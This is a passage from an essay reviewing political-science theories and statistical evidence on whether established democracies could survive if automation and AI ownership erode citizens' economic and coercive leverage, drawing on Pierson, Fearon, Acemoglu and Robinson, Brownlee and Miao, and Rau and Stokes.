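The power mechanism seems more vulnerable, because it can also work against citizens. Pierson describes how a group with political authority can change the rules in its own favour, which gives it more authority still. Workers who gained the vote did some of this when they elected parties that strengthened unions and paid for schools. But if the owners of AI systems gained a small advantage in lobbying, they could use it to get lower taxes or weaker competition rules, and spend part of the proceeds on more lobbying. This might be hard to see from outside. Pierson argues that when power becomes very unequal, the weaker side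 may stop fighting openly because it expects to lose.

Voters would still have the state's legal authority on their side. A parliament can tax a data centre whether or not anybody works in it, and elected politicians have careers that depend on votes. Institutions can also gain new defenders as old ones weaken. Most welfare states have outlasted the decline of the unions that helped build them, partly because so many people came to depend on the benefits. Still, legal authority only helps if officials and police carry out parliament's decisions when rich opponents resist.

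In a self-reinforcing process, an event that would have had a large effect early on may have none if it comes too late. A tax on the owners of AI, or a limit on political donations, therefore has a better chance of passing before the owners' advantage has grown. The same law might fail twenty years later even if more voters supported it.

Legitimation is the mechanism least obviously connected to work. In Mahoney's account, an early precedent shapes what people consider appropriate, so each lawful handover of power makes a lawful handover seem more natural the next time. But some arguments for the vote appeal to what people contribute. American colonists objected to taxation without representation, and campaigners for a lower voting age in the United States argued that men old enough to fight were old enough to vote. Until 1918, Britain barred people who received poor relief from voting.

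People who have never been able to work can vote in most democracies, and few people object. This suggests that the case for universal suffrage now rests more on equal standing than on contribution, and equal standing would survive automation. It is unclear how secure this basis for suffrage is, because no democracy has had an electorate that lived mostly on public payments and had never paid much tax. Pensioners are a large and influential group who depend on public payments, but most of them have worked.

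How much people's beliefs protect democracy also depends on whether their cooperation is needed. An official who refuses to falsify an election protects democracy because the plotters need that official's help. If machines could replace officials and soldiers, ordinary people's disapproval would matter much less. Legitimation would then depend mainly on the beliefs of those who own and command the machines. They may well believe in democracy, having grown up in one, but their children and grandchildren may not.

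The kind of support an institution has seems to affect what it can survive. Italy and Sweden both had stable party systems after the Second World War, each with one dominant party. Sweden's Social Democrats lost office in 1976, and the party system continued much as before. Italy's Christian Democrats relied on patronage, and when corruption scandals and defeat cut them off from state resources in the early 1990s, the old party system collapsed. Italian democracy survived, presumably because it had other supports. The decades of stability alone could not have shown which party system would survive the defeat of its leading party.

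### Change without abolition

Institutions can also keep their names while turning into something else. Thelen's *Comment les institutions évoluent* (2013), the French translation of a 2003 chapter, is about profound change in their form and functions. Streeck and Thelen (2005) described several ways such change can build up gradually, and Mahoney and Thelen (2010) developed the scheme.

The most visible form of institutional change is displacement, in which new rules replace old ones. In layering, legislators add new rules and leave the old ones in force. If a government lets well-off people leave a public health scheme for private insurance, for example, the scheme remains but may slowly lose their support. In conversion, people put existing rules to a new use. American employers once imposed job classifications on workers to control them, but unions attached so many of their own rules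 to these classifications that eventually the unions defended the system and the employers attacked it.

Drift occurs when rules stay the same but their effects change because circumstances have changed. The US federal minimum wage rose to $7.25 an hour in 2009. Because Congress did not raise it again for more than fifteen years, inflation steadily reduced what it could buy, without any vote to lower it.

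Drift is therefore the form of change to expect when circumstances change quickly and rules are hard to change. Constitutions often require large majorities for amendments, which helps protect elections from abolition but also makes it hard to update rules that no longer work. People who gain from the drift only need to block new laws. In Mahoney and Thelen's scheme, drift is most likely where opponents can veto new rules and officials have some leeway in applying the old ones.

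Politicians also have little reason to deal with problems that develop slowly. In 1981, an adviser asked David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, to address the long-term finances of Social Security. Stockman reportedly said, in a remark Pierson quotes, that he didn't want to waste political capital on "some other guy's problem in [the year] 2010."

The right to strike could drift in this way if a country kept its strike laws unchanged while walkouts stopped less and less of its production. Parliament would have less practical power over taxation if the main taxpayers could easily move abroad. The vote is less exposed to drift because a ballot counts the same whatever the voter earns, but the elected government might be able to do less. In such a country, democracy would weaken even though its formal institutions remained and nobody broke a law.

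### Institutions that weaken their own support

An institution can also help cause the change in circumstances that threatens it. In Avner Greif and David Laitin's 2004 theory, people follow an institution's rules as long as doing so is in their interest, given conditions that seem fixed at the time. But following the rules gradually changes some of those conditions, such as each group's wealth or military strength. Greif and Laitin call an institution self-reinforcing if these changes let it survive in a wider range of situations, and self-undermining if they narrow that range.

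One example compares medieval Venice and Genoa. In Genoa, the leading clans kept the peace because each was strong enough to deter the others. Every clan therefore had a reason to keep building up its strength, and civil war eventually broke out. Venice limited what a clan could gain by seizing control of the city, so its clans had less reason to arm themselves, and the arrangement grew stronger over time.

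Democracies could undermine themselves in a similar way if, by protecting property and paying for research, they speed up the automation that makes citizens less necessary. The elite in the earlier example loses 24 percent of its income to taxes and would lose 40 percent in a coup, so at first only a shock that cut the cost of a coup by more than 16 percentage points would make one worthwhile. If automation lowers this cost by 4 points every decade, a coup would cost 28 percent after thirty years, and a shock of 5 points would be enough.

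Over the same thirty years, democracy might also gain support through habit, expectations and the growing number of people with a stake in it. Greif and Laitin's theory doesn't settle which effect would be larger, but it shows that a democracy can remain stable for a long time while its margin of safety shrinks.

### Does persistence explain anything?

A sceptic could say that path dependence doesn't explain why democracy lasts, because the evidence that democracy is path dependent is that it has lasted. Pierson's own evidence is open to a similar objection. He cites a study in which the sociologist Theda Skocpol tracked 58 American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1 percent of the population, or half that if they admitted only men or only women. Of the 40 founded before 1900, ten were still above the threshold a century or more after their founding. Pierson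 counts this as striking continuity, but the other thirty had dropped below the threshold, even if some were still large. Without knowing how many would have lasted if nothing had reinforced them, it is hard to say whether ten is a lot.

The best reply is to specify the mechanism and look for evidence of it other than democracy's survival. If coordination keeps democracy going, we should see would-be plotters abandon their plans because they can't find partners. If legitimation does, we should see some officials refuse illegal orders even when they would gain by obeying. These explanations are not circular, because researchers could look for such cases and find none.

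The complaint that the theory rarely predicts when persistence will end is harder to answer. Pierson writes that change stays within bounds "until something erodes or swamps the mechanisms of reproduction." No outcome could refute this claim unless someone specifies beforehand what would erode those mechanisms. Mexico is a more encouraging case. Its long-ruling party, the PRI, kept workers loyal with jobs and benefits, so one would expect a long economic crisis to weaken it, and the crisis that began in the 1980s did. But scholars drew this lesson when the crisis was already under way, and even a prediction made in advance would have identified a danger without giving a date.

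Many economics papers report that some feature of a region's distant past predicts its condition today, but these studies face a statistical objection. Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so two unrelated features can have similar geographic patterns by chance. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly re-examined 27 of these papers. Kelly replaced the historical variable with artificial noise that was also similar in neighbouring places, and found that the noise often predicted present conditions better than the historical variable did.

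Hans-Joachim Voth, an economic historian, defended this field in a 2021 survey. He distinguished studies that track one thing over time, such as a particular prejudice, from studies that link an old event to a different kind of modern outcome. Researchers can also reduce the problem by comparing places just on either side of an old border, which are otherwise much alike.

This dispute has limited bearing on whether an established democracy could survive automation. Most of the contested studies compare regions across centuries rather than following individual democracies as their citizens lose leverage. Even a genuine correlation doesn't show why the differences between regions lasted, so it can't show whether the same mechanism would still work if hardly anyone needed citizens' labour.

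## Models in which democracy lasts because losers accept defeat

Models of self-enforcing democracy start with a defeated president's decision about whether to leave office, which the urn model leaves out. No outside authority can make the most powerful people in a country obey an election result, so democracy lasts only if each side does better by accepting the result than by fighting it. Przeworski introduced this idea in his 1991 book *Democracy and the Market*. Institutions matter in this account because rules affect what a party can expect from the next election, and leverage matters because force affects what it can expect from a fight.

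### What a losing party compares

Suppose a party has just lost an election and has an even chance of winning the next one. Winning is worth 100 to it. Losing is worth 40, because losers keep their property, their freedom and some seats in parliament, so accepting defeat is worth 70 on average. A successful rebellion would be worth 120, since the party could then rule without opposition, and a failed one would be worth nothing. The party does better by rebelling only if its chance of success is above 70/120, or about 58 percent.

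If a rebellion has a 30 percent chance of succeeding, it is worth 36 to the party, and the party waits for the next election. If the party's allies then gain control of automated weapons and surveillance that raise the chance to 70 percent, rebellion is worth 84 and the party fights, even though neither the constitution nor the party's opinion of democracy has changed.

Rules can change the result too, because they affect how much losers keep and how likely they are to return to office.

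| What losing is worth | Chance of winning next time | Value of accepting defeat | Rebellion pays if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 70 | 58% |
| 0 | 50% | 50 | 42% |
| 40 | 20% | 52 | 43% |
| 80 | 50% | 90 | 75% |

In the last row, a party with a 70 percent chance of rebelling successfully would still accept defeat, so better protection for losers can offset some change in the balance of force. But even if losing were as good as winning, accepting defeat would be worth only 100, and a party with more than an 83 percent chance of success would rebel. The drawback of protecting losers this well is that elections decide less.

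The winners could instead offer the losers money. In the published version of *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, James Fearon (2011) considers a ruling faction that loses an election but controls the army. The faction may prefer to fight because it can't trust the winners to keep paying. A party system in which today's losers may win later can solve this problem, but it gives voters less control over politicians. This is presumably because a party that expects to return to office has less reason to govern well.

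Both sides have to prefer elections, and an earlier draft, Fearon's *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2006), has a formal version of Przeworski's argument for two parties, the rich and the poor. Either can try to seize power permanently, and fighting destroys a share *d* of what they are fighting over. If *e* is the rich party's chance of winning an election and *f* its chance of winning a fight, both sides do better with elections when

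(1 − *d*)*f* ≤ *e* ≤ (1 − *d*)*f* + *d*

Suppose fighting destroys 30 percent of the economy and the rich win 40 percent of elections. If the rich would win 30 percent of fights, democracy is stable, because 40 percent falls within the required range of 21 to 51 percent of elections. If they would win 70 percent of fights, they rebel, because they would accept democracy only if they won at least 49 percent of elections. The stable range is as wide as the share of the economy that fighting destroys. Automation could therefore threaten democracy even without favouring either side, if it narrowed this range by letting the winner of a fight take over a nearly intact economy.

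Greater wealth, however, could help democracy survive. Przeworski (2005) argues in *Democracy as an equilibrium* that democracy survives in developed countries because "too much is at stake in turning against it." As Fearon notes, Przeworski assumes that everyone is physically insecure without elections and so enjoys their income less. If AI made all sides richer, they would have more to lose from a dictatorship. This argument would be weaker for people whose own machines could keep them safe.

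Przeworski also concludes that democracy can last without a constitution that limits redistribution. The parties limit redistribution themselves to avoid a fight, much as in the semi-consolidated democracies that Acemoglu and Robinson describe.

### Why vote at all?

Fearon objects that Przeworski's argument doesn't explain why parties would use elections. If the purpose is to take turns in power, the parties could toss a coin, and they could weight the coin to match each side's chances of winning a fight, which they can't do with an election. They could also let one side govern and divide the benefits in a fixed proportion.

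In his defence of minimalist democracy, Przeworski argues that taking turns in power is safer than making an agreement with a dictator. No agreement could cover every situation, and the dictator could use whatever powers it left open to weaken the other side. Voting also has an advantage over tossing a coin to decide who governs, because it shows how many people are on each side and so who would probably win a civil war. But he adds that votes stop providing this information once "the ability to wage war becomes professionalized and technical."

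That is very close to what determinists fear from automated weapons. But losing parties also leave office in countries with professional armies. Either votes were never mainly a count of potential fighters, or it still matters that professional soldiers might refuse to fight for a usurper.

Fearon's own explanation is that elections help citizens control rulers. Suppose a ruler collects 100 a year and values each year's money at 90 percent of the previous year's. Keeping 10 a year forever is then worth 100 to her, the same as stealing all 100 once and being thrown out. So citizens can get as much as 90 a year if they would depose a ruler who kept more than 10.

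Each citizen may know only how the ruler has treated them personally. If small protests go unnoticed, the ruler can cheat people one at a time. Elections solve this problem in two ways. Everyone can see whether an election takes place on time, so if the ruler cancels it, citizens all know to protest at the same moment. The result also shows them how many others are dissatisfied.

Elections can also spare citizens much unrest. People often can't tell whether they are worse off because the ruler stole from them or because of bad luck. Without elections, they would have to rebel in every bad period to deter her from stealing. If they can vote her out, they need to rebel only if she refuses to go. In Fearon's model she never refuses, because she knows they would rebel.

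### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

Citizens often disagree about whether a ruler has done wrong, especially if some of them benefited from the ruler's actions. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem. In its model, a ruler can violate the rights of either of two groups. Resistance is costly and succeeds only if both groups resist.

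Suppose each group has 10 a year. The ruler takes 6 from the first group and gives 2 of it to the second, and joining the resistance would cost the second group 1. The second group would have 12 this year if it stood aside and 9 if it helped. But if it stands aside, the first group won't help when the ruler tries to take 6 from the second, which would then have 4 a year from next year instead of 10. Helping is clearly better if the second group expects the first to help it in return, but otherwise it does better to stand aside and take the 2.

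Both outcomes are stable and can occur in countries with the same wealth and weapons. A constitution helps citizens reach the better one by giving them a shared definition of a violation. If it limits presidents to two terms, for example, people who disagree about nearly everything else can still agree that seeking a third is a violation.

Rulers can get around this by moving slowly. Fearon points out that elected leaders often undermine democracy in steps too small to signal that it is time to revolt. They might ban one opponent, buy a television station and later add some votes in a few districts. Independent election observers can make such fraud easier to see and may also deter it. Fearon cites Susan Hyde's study of Armenia's 2003 presidential election, in which observers were assigned to polling stations practically at random. The incumbent's first-round vote was almost 6 percent lower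 at the stations with observers.

Fearon also cites the speed with which democracy spread after 1989 as evidence that coordination matters. The proportion of countries that were democracies rose from about a third to almost half in four years. Of the 31 transitions between 1989 and 1992, 18 took place outside Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. These countries are unlikely to have all reached some critical level of income or equality at the same time. People may well have learned from protests abroad that they could act together. But some dictators also lost foreign money and weapons when the Cold War ended, so the balance of force changed along with people's expectations.

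### Coordination without the capacity to do harm

To stop a usurper, citizens must act together and do enough damage. Institutions can help them coordinate, but how much damage they can do depends on material conditions, such as who runs the power stations and who has the weapons. In Fearon's model, a ruler falls if at least *k* of the *n* citizens rebel. An election date or a constitution can lead citizens to rebel at the same time, but it doesn't determine *k*.

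Strong coordination can make up for a partial loss of citizens' ability to bring down a government, but not for a complete one. Suppose a tenth of the population can bring down a government, and automated policing raises the share needed to six tenths. A very well organised population might still succeed. But if even the whole population could not bring the government down, the ruler would have no reason to give citizens anything, however well they coordinated.

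Coordination can increase citizens' capacity to resist. Protest usually becomes safer as more people join. As long as a government still depends on soldiers, a large crowd may also persuade them to change sides, as happened in Ukraine in 2004.

People can also enforce rules without a state. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) gives the examples of ancient Athens, medieval Iceland and California during the gold rush, where considerable legal order existed without a central force to impose it. But these communities could punish an offender because ordinary members could hurt him, for instance by refusing to deal with him. Citizens of an automated state might fully agree on what the law required but have no comparable way to punish a government that ignored it.

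Even then, a few people, such as military commanders or the engineers who maintain the machines, would probably keep some leverage. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, explains why a leader may want to give such people the means to depose him. A leader who can cheat his supporters one by one will struggle to recruit any. If they meet in a council that could bring him down, they can trust his promises, so he gains by accepting the council.

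Some checks on the ruler could therefore survive automation as long as the ruler needed anybody's help. Elections might survive too. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2016) treats them as a way for elites to share power among themselves. But elections can serve this purpose, or reassure investors, without universal suffrage.

### Captured democracy

Elections can also survive while the rich get their way on policy. In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) model a democracy in which the vote gives citizens de jure power, but an elite can respond by buying de facto power through lobbying, bribery, control of parties or hired violence. In their earlier model, the threat of revolt led elites to concede the vote. In this one, they study how much power citizens gain from having it.

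Elites have an advantage because they are few. Suppose ten landowners employ 1,000 workers, and a law that holds down wages would take 2 from each worker and give 200 to each landowner. Each landowner has good reason to spend heavily on getting the law passed. Each worker would save only 2 by stopping it and may leave the effort to others. In the model, citizens contribute nothing if they outnumber the elite by enough, though they sometimes mobilise anyway, at random.

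Suppose democracy adds 50 units to the citizens' power, and each unit of money buys the elite one unit of power. If each landowner spends 5 more units of money, the elite wins as often as it did before democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson show that under certain conditions elites will choose to spend exactly this much more. The elite is then 50 units poorer, and the workers' chance of good wages is the same as under dictatorship.

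The offset is complete only if the elite's money is as effective in a democracy as in a dictatorship and each extra unit of power costs the same. If money buys less influence in a democracy, the offset is partial and citizens gain something from the vote. So limits on political donations, or a police force that stops local intimidation, matter to whether elections change anything.

A further version of the model also assumes that abolishing elections takes more power than controlling economic policy. Suppose it takes 30 units more, and the citizens have 100 units of power while the elite has 120. The elite then gets its economic policy but can't end democracy, an outcome Acemoglu and Robinson call captured democracy. Elections may continue for a long time, and the elite may even get its preferred economic policy more often than under dictatorship, because it spends more in the hope of abolishing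 democracy as well. That last result depends on how the citizens' strength is assumed to vary from one period to the next, and under other assumptions the elite may get its way no more often than under dictatorship.

Citizens in the model keep some influence in a captured democracy, and they still prefer it to a dictatorship if they care enough about the public services they still control.

The main historical example is the American South. After the Civil War, former slaves gained the vote, but landowners kept a low-wage plantation economy by restricting workers' movement, intimidating them and then taking the vote away. More effective reforms took almost another hundred years. This is good evidence that de facto power can defeat a change in the law, but a weaker example of democratic forms surviving, since a state that keeps most of its black citizens from voting fails even a minimal test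 of democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson's Latin American examples fit better, because economic institutions that favoured elites persisted there during democratic periods.

The model gives determinists some support, because voters in it get little from their legal rights if the rich have enough power of other kinds. But institutions also matter. The elite has to spend more because citizens have the vote, and elections survive because they are hard to abolish. If democracy gives citizens a large enough advantage, the elite may find it pointless to invest in power at all, and democracy then becomes permanent. The same conditions may also support an outcome in which the elite keeps investing, so which outcome occurs can depend partly on what people expect.

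A modest increase in citizens' legal power can leave them worse off, because the elite then loses more under democracy and may spend much more to counter it. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest combining political reform with economic reform, as in England after 1688, when Parliament gained power and old trading monopolies ended. By that reasoning, a country that expected automation to enrich a small group would do better to spread ownership of capital as well as strengthen voting rights.

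An owner who employs almost no one gains nothing by holding down wages, so automation would remove one reason for elites to seek control, though avoiding taxes on capital could easily become a bigger one. In the model, the elite is more likely to dominate if it has fewer members or if its spending becomes more effective. Both changes seem plausible if a handful of companies own the most capable AI systems and can use them to influence politics.

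### Values that grow with democracy

Besley and Persson (2018), in *Democratic Values and Institutions*, drop the assumption that one government can bind the next. Every ruler in their model is free to choose autocracy. The restraint on rulers is the share of "concerned" citizens, who will protest for democracy out of conviction if the burden of protesting is low enough. Other citizens would protest only for private gain, which is never large enough to make them do so.

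This share changes from one generation to the next. People who care about democracy are happier than others under it and less happy without it. The young tend to copy those who seem to be doing well, so democratic values spread where people expect democracy and fade where they expect autocracy. Stronger democratic values make it harder for rulers to impose autocracy, which helps the values spread further.

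Suppose every ruler keeps democracy if more than 70 percent of citizens are concerned and chooses autocracy if fewer than 30 percent are. In between, the choice depends on circumstances, such as how much natural resource revenue a ruler could keep. Values spread above a tipping point, say 50 percent, and fade below it.

Suppose 60 percent of a country's people hold democratic values, which puts it above the tipping point. A temporary shock, such as a jump in oil prices, might tempt its ruler into autocracy, but democratic values would continue to spread and democracy would eventually become secure. A permanent shock can move the tipping point. If repression becomes permanently easier and the tipping point rises to 65 percent, the same country would be below it. Democracy might survive for another generation or so in favourable circumstances, but the values that supported it would fade.

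Undoing the shock later might not help. If the share of concerned citizens had already fallen to 45 percent, the country would continue towards autocracy even if the tipping point returned to 50 percent. Timing matters for the same reason in Pierson's account of path dependence.

This model also depends on citizens' leverage, though less obviously. Besley and Persson assume that autocracy would never be worthwhile if all citizens were concerned, because too many would protest. That assumption might fail if the government had sufficiently effective automated forces. They also suggest that economic growth can help democracy because higher wages make repression more expensive, but that connection would weaken if machines replaced the police.

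The survey evidence fits the idea that experience shapes values. Across the countries in the World Values Survey, about 60 percent of people rate the importance of democracy at 9 or 10 out of 10. Within former colonies, people who had turned 16 before independence were less likely than younger people to rate it that highly, and the gap was about a tenth of the world average. Besley and Persson found a similar gap for people who grew up under Soviet domination, but it was not statistically significant when they looked only at the 16 countries concerned. These correlations bear on how values form, but they can't show how well values restrain a ruler who has little to fear from protest.

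### Stable until the threshold

In these models too, leverage can change a great deal before anything visible happens. The losing party in the first example accepts defeat whether its chance of winning a fight is 10 or 57 percent, so peaceful handovers of power don't reveal how close the loser is to rebelling. In Fearon's model, citizens never have to rebel as long as elections work, so nobody learns how many would.

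Real countries do suffer shocks, so a long record of survival is some evidence that a democracy is sturdy. Suppose an observer thinks a democracy is equally likely to be fragile, with a 2 percent chance of breakdown each year, or sturdy, with a 0.1 percent chance. After fifty years without a breakdown, the probability that it is sturdy rises from 50 to about 72 percent. But even a fragile democracy has more than a one in three chance of lasting that long.

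This calculation also assumes that the risk was the same throughout. If automation changed the balance of force five years ago, and the earlier record can't be used to estimate the new risk, only the last five years count. They would raise the probability from 50 to just 52 percent.

Surviving a crisis is better evidence that a democracy will last than a quiet decade is, because it shows that the democracy could withstand at least some strain at the time. But the reason it survived matters. If a coup failed because soldiers refused their orders, its failure is weak evidence that democracy would survive a coup that needed hardly any soldiers.

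## Statistical studies of which democracies survive

Political scientists estimate how likely a democracy is to break down by recording features such as income and age for each of the world's democracies every year, then comparing those that fell with those that lasted. The clearest pattern concerns wealth. In their 1997 article *Modernization*, Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported that, excluding the major fuel exporters, no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per head than Argentina had in 1975, the year before its coup.

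They also distinguished the emergence of democracy from its survival. In their view, growing richer doesn't make a dictatorship more likely to become democratic, but a democracy that starts in a rich country, for whatever reason, tends to last. Other researchers have disputed the claim about emergence, while the claim about survival has held up much better.

Boix counts 69 democratic breakdowns between 1800 and 2007. Half happened in countries with incomes below $2,500 per head, a third in countries between $2,500 and $5,000, and the remaining dozen or so in countries between $5,000 and $10,000. None happened above $10,000.

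The lack of breakdowns doesn't show that the risk is zero. For most of those two centuries hardly any country was that rich, so there were few chances to see a rich democracy fall. If the record contained 1,000 country-years above $10,000 (a country-year is one country observed for one year), a true risk of 0.3 percent a year would still produce no breakdowns about one time in twenty. Over a century, that annual risk adds up to about a 26 percent chance of breakdown.

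*Why Democracies Survive* (Brownlee and Miao, 2022) uses a larger dataset, covering 5,563 country-years and 235 periods of democracy between 1920 and 2019. Its measure of income excludes oil and similar rents. The last column of the table converts its estimates into a yearly risk, assuming the risk stays constant over the twenty years.

| Income per head | Chance that democracy lasts 20 years | Implied yearly risk of breakdown |
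|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | slightly over one in three | about 5% |
| $5,000 | 60% | 2.5% |
| $10,000 | 75% | 1.4% |
| $20,000 | 97% | 0.15% |

Argentina's income per person in 1975 was about $16,400 in 2017 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries. Turkey is the main exception to the old rule that democracies don't break down in countries richer than that. Its democracy ended sometime between 2016 and 2018, when the country was 70 percent richer than Argentina had been, or 23 percent richer without the price adjustment. The Maldives is a smaller exception. Most breakdowns between 2000 and 2019 still fit the pattern, since 73 percent of them happened in countries with less than half of Argentina's 1975 income.

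### Backsliding that stops short of breakdown

Brownlee and Miao also asked how often erosion ends in dictatorship. They counted a democracy as backsliding if its score on V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, which runs from 0 to 1, fell by at least 0.1 between 2000 and 2019. Of the 30 backsliders, eight (about 27 percent) broke down. Of the 95 other democracies, 20 (about 21 percent) broke down without such a decline beforehand. In these data, backsliding was hardly a warning sign of breakdown.

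They mention another study, however, in which more than two thirds of the democracies that had backslid since 1900 eventually broke down. The difference may come partly from the short period Brownlee and Miao examined. A democracy that began to erode in 2015 had only four years to break down before their data ended.

They attribute the survival of these democracies largely to institutions. A leader who wants to rule indefinitely has to defeat both the rival parties and former supporters who liked a strong president but don't want a permanent one. In Ecuador, Rafael Correa had won three elections, and some observers thought he looked like a president for life. But by 2017 he had dropped his plans for re-election and backed Lenín Moreno, who reversed much of what Correa had done. Moreno handed power to the opposition in 2021.

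Brownlee and Miao say this defence works where large-scale repression is not an option and the army stays out of politics. Correa needed a coalition because he couldn't force his opponents to obey. A president with a loyal automated police force might need a much smaller coalition.

The *Journal of Democracy* printed several replies. Mounk (2022), in *The Danger Is Real*, objected that it was too early to count Hungary and the United States as democracies that had survived backsliding. Ginsburg, in *The Value of ‘Tyrannophobia’*, thought the line between backsliding and breakdown was less sharp than Brownlee and Miao made it. He agreed that erosion was the more realistic worry for the United States, but added that public alarm about would-be tyrants may be one reason democracies survive. If so, their survival does not show that the alarm was unnecessary. Bermeo (2022), in *Questioning Backsliding*,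 asked how recent changes in capitalism and party competition affect democracies' resilience, which is close to the question AI raises.

In their rejoinder, *A Quiet Consensus*, Brownlee and Miao (2022) noted that their critics generally agreed that wealthy democracies endure. Events since then have partly supported them, though less so in the United States. In September 2022 they wrote that it wasn't hard to imagine ordinary ends to the careers of Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil, Jarosław Kaczyński in Poland and Viktor Orbán in Hungary. Bolsonaro lost an election the following month, Kaczyński's party lost power in 2023, and Orbán lost in 2026.

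### Whether older democracies are safer

If institutions reinforce themselves, a democracy should become safer as it ages. The political scientist Milan Svolik tested this in a 2015 article and found a large and lasting fall in the risk of military coups somewhere between a democracy's 17th and 20th year. He found no age at which democracies became safe from takeover by their own elected leaders.

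The period between the world wars is a harder test, because a severe crisis hit old and new democracies at the same time. Nearly two thirds of the world's democracies collapsed in the 1920s and 1930s. Brownlee and Miao estimate that the yearly risk of breakdown was 2 percentage points higher than in later periods, enough by itself to end a third of democracies within twenty years. But most of the democracies that collapsed were new, such as those of Poland, Germany and Austria. Democracy survived in Britain, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries, except where a foreign army invaded.

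Agnes Cornell, Jørgen Møller and Svend-Erik Skaaning, who studied this period in detail, attribute the difference largely to longer experience of democracy and to strong parties and associations. This is probably the best statistical support for institutional persistence. The old democracies survived even though the Depression came closer than most crises to removing the economic need for citizens. In 1933 about a quarter of American workers had no job, and people whom nobody wants to employ can't hurt an employer by striking. The comparison with automation is limited, however, because most people expected the jobs to come back, and within a decade governments needed nearly everybody for the war.

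Older democracies were also generally richer than newer ones, and many had been neutral or victorious in the First World War. With only a few dozen countries, it is difficult to separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of age.

Any comparison by age is also skewed because the weakest democracies tend to break down first. Suppose there are 100 new democracies, half with an 8 percent risk of breakdown each year and half with a 0.5 percent risk. The average risk at the start is 4.25 percent. After twenty years, about nine of the fragile democracies and 45 of the sturdy ones remain, and the average risk has fallen to 1.8 percent. A researcher would find that older democracies were safer, even though no democracy had become safer with age.

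In 2008, Svolik used a statistical model to separate democracies that had consolidated from those that had merely been lucky so far. Economic development made consolidation more likely. Recessions brought on breakdowns, but only in democracies that had not consolidated, so the results fit Acemoglu and Robinson's view that coups come in hard times only for those democracies. But the model can only sort democracies by how they fared in the conditions they faced. A democracy that was safe from every recession of the twentieth century might still be vulnerable to a permanent fall in the demand for labour.

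### Inequality and erosion

Age and wealth protect democracies much less well against erosion. Rau and Stokes (2025), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, examined 92 countries from 1995 to 2020. They counted a democracy as eroding if its leader's pursuit of power had weakened both the restraints imposed by courts and the legislature and those imposed by voters, the press and civil society. They found 23 spells of erosion in 22 countries, lasting nine years on average.

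One of the strongest predictors was income inequality, which they measured with the Gini coefficient. It is 0 if everyone has the same income and 100 if one person has everything. In their simplest model, the probability *p* that a country is eroding in a given year follows from

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −4.934 + 0.067 × Gini

The United States had a Gini of 38.4 after taxes and benefits in 2017. The right-hand side is then −2.361, so the odds of erosion are about 0.094 to 1, and *p* is 8.6 percent. Rau and Stokes give 8.4 percent, presumably because they used unrounded coefficients. For Sweden, with a Gini of 26.4, the same steps give 4.0 percent. Rau and Stokes report 31 percent for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in their data, which corresponds to a Gini of about 62.

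These figures are the chance that a country is in the middle of a spell of erosion. The chance that a new spell begins is much smaller, because a spell lasts nine years on average. If spells last equally long everywhere, dividing the odds of being in one by nine gives an estimate of the chance that one begins.

| Country | Chance of being in a spell of erosion | Rough chance that a spell begins in a given year |
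|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| United States | 8.6% | 1% |
| South Africa | 31% | 5% |

The link with inequality appeared in more than 100 versions of the model, including some that used wealth instead of income or different lists of countries where democracy was eroding. It also appeared when Rau and Stokes compared each country with itself at other times, which makes it less likely that some fixed trait of unequal countries, such as a colonial past, explains the result.

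Wealth mattered much less than inequality. In one model, income per head had almost no effect once Rau and Stokes accounted for inequality. In another, which also accounted for a worldwide trend, democracy was somewhat more likely to erode in poorer countries. But moving a country from the median to the 75th percentile of inequality raised its risk more than twice as much as a comparable drop in the income ranking.

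Rau and Stokes found no evidence that older democracies were safer from erosion, even when they left out the United States. That agrees with Svolik's finding about takeovers by elected leaders. But Rau and Stokes's sample leaves out democracies that fell to coups and most of those founded after 1995, so it contains few very young ones. It can show that a hundred-year-old democracy is no safer from erosion than a thirty-year-old one, but it is a poor guide to whether the first ten years are dangerous. With only 22 eroding countries, the test could also easily miss a modest effect of age.

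### How inequality might do the damage

These results do not by themselves support material determinism, because inequality is not the same as a lack of leverage. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a rich elite ends democracy to escape taxes unless citizens have enough leverage to stop it. Rau and Stokes instead describe voters who feel left behind, lose faith in courts, legislatures and parties, and elect a leader who promises to sweep these institutions aside. In their account, inequality also makes parties' supporters more hostile to each other, so they forgive their own leader's abuses to keep the other side out. Some of these leaders reduced inequality, as Correa did in Ecuador and Evo Morales did in Bolivia.

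Polarisation accounts for only part of the connection between inequality and erosion. When comparing a randomly chosen eroding country with a randomly chosen non-eroding one, a model with polarisation and the year assigns the higher risk to the eroding one 83 percent of the time. Adding inequality raises this to 88 percent. The remaining link may be direct or may run through something Rau and Stokes did not measure, such as the strength of unions.

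On their account, democracy erodes because citizens use the vote badly, not because they have lost the means to defend it. If automation widened the income gap, it could cause this erosion long before it removed anyone's capacity to strike. Government policy would matter a great deal, since Rau and Stokes's main measure counts income after taxes and benefits. An automated country that shared its income widely could have a low Gini even if wages had almost disappeared.

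We can't use the formula to predict what would happen if a democracy did not share its wealth. Entering a Gini of 80 gives a probability of about 60 percent, but no democracy in the data had a Gini close to that.

Studies of complete breakdown have more mixed findings on inequality. In a 2009 article, Christian Houle found that inequality makes democracies more likely to break down but has no clear effect on whether dictatorships become democratic. He measured inequality by the share of industrial value added that goes to capital, which is roughly the reverse of a labour share, so his result is more directly relevant to automation than one based on the Gini coefficient. But it doesn't show whether low labour shares hurt democracy because workers are poor or because they are weak.

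Against this, Boix cites a 2021 working paper he wrote with Pablo Beramendi and Daniel Stegmueller, covering all sovereign countries since 1900. They found that a high level of development cancels the harm inequality does to democratic stability. That fits his view that people mind taxes less as they get richer.

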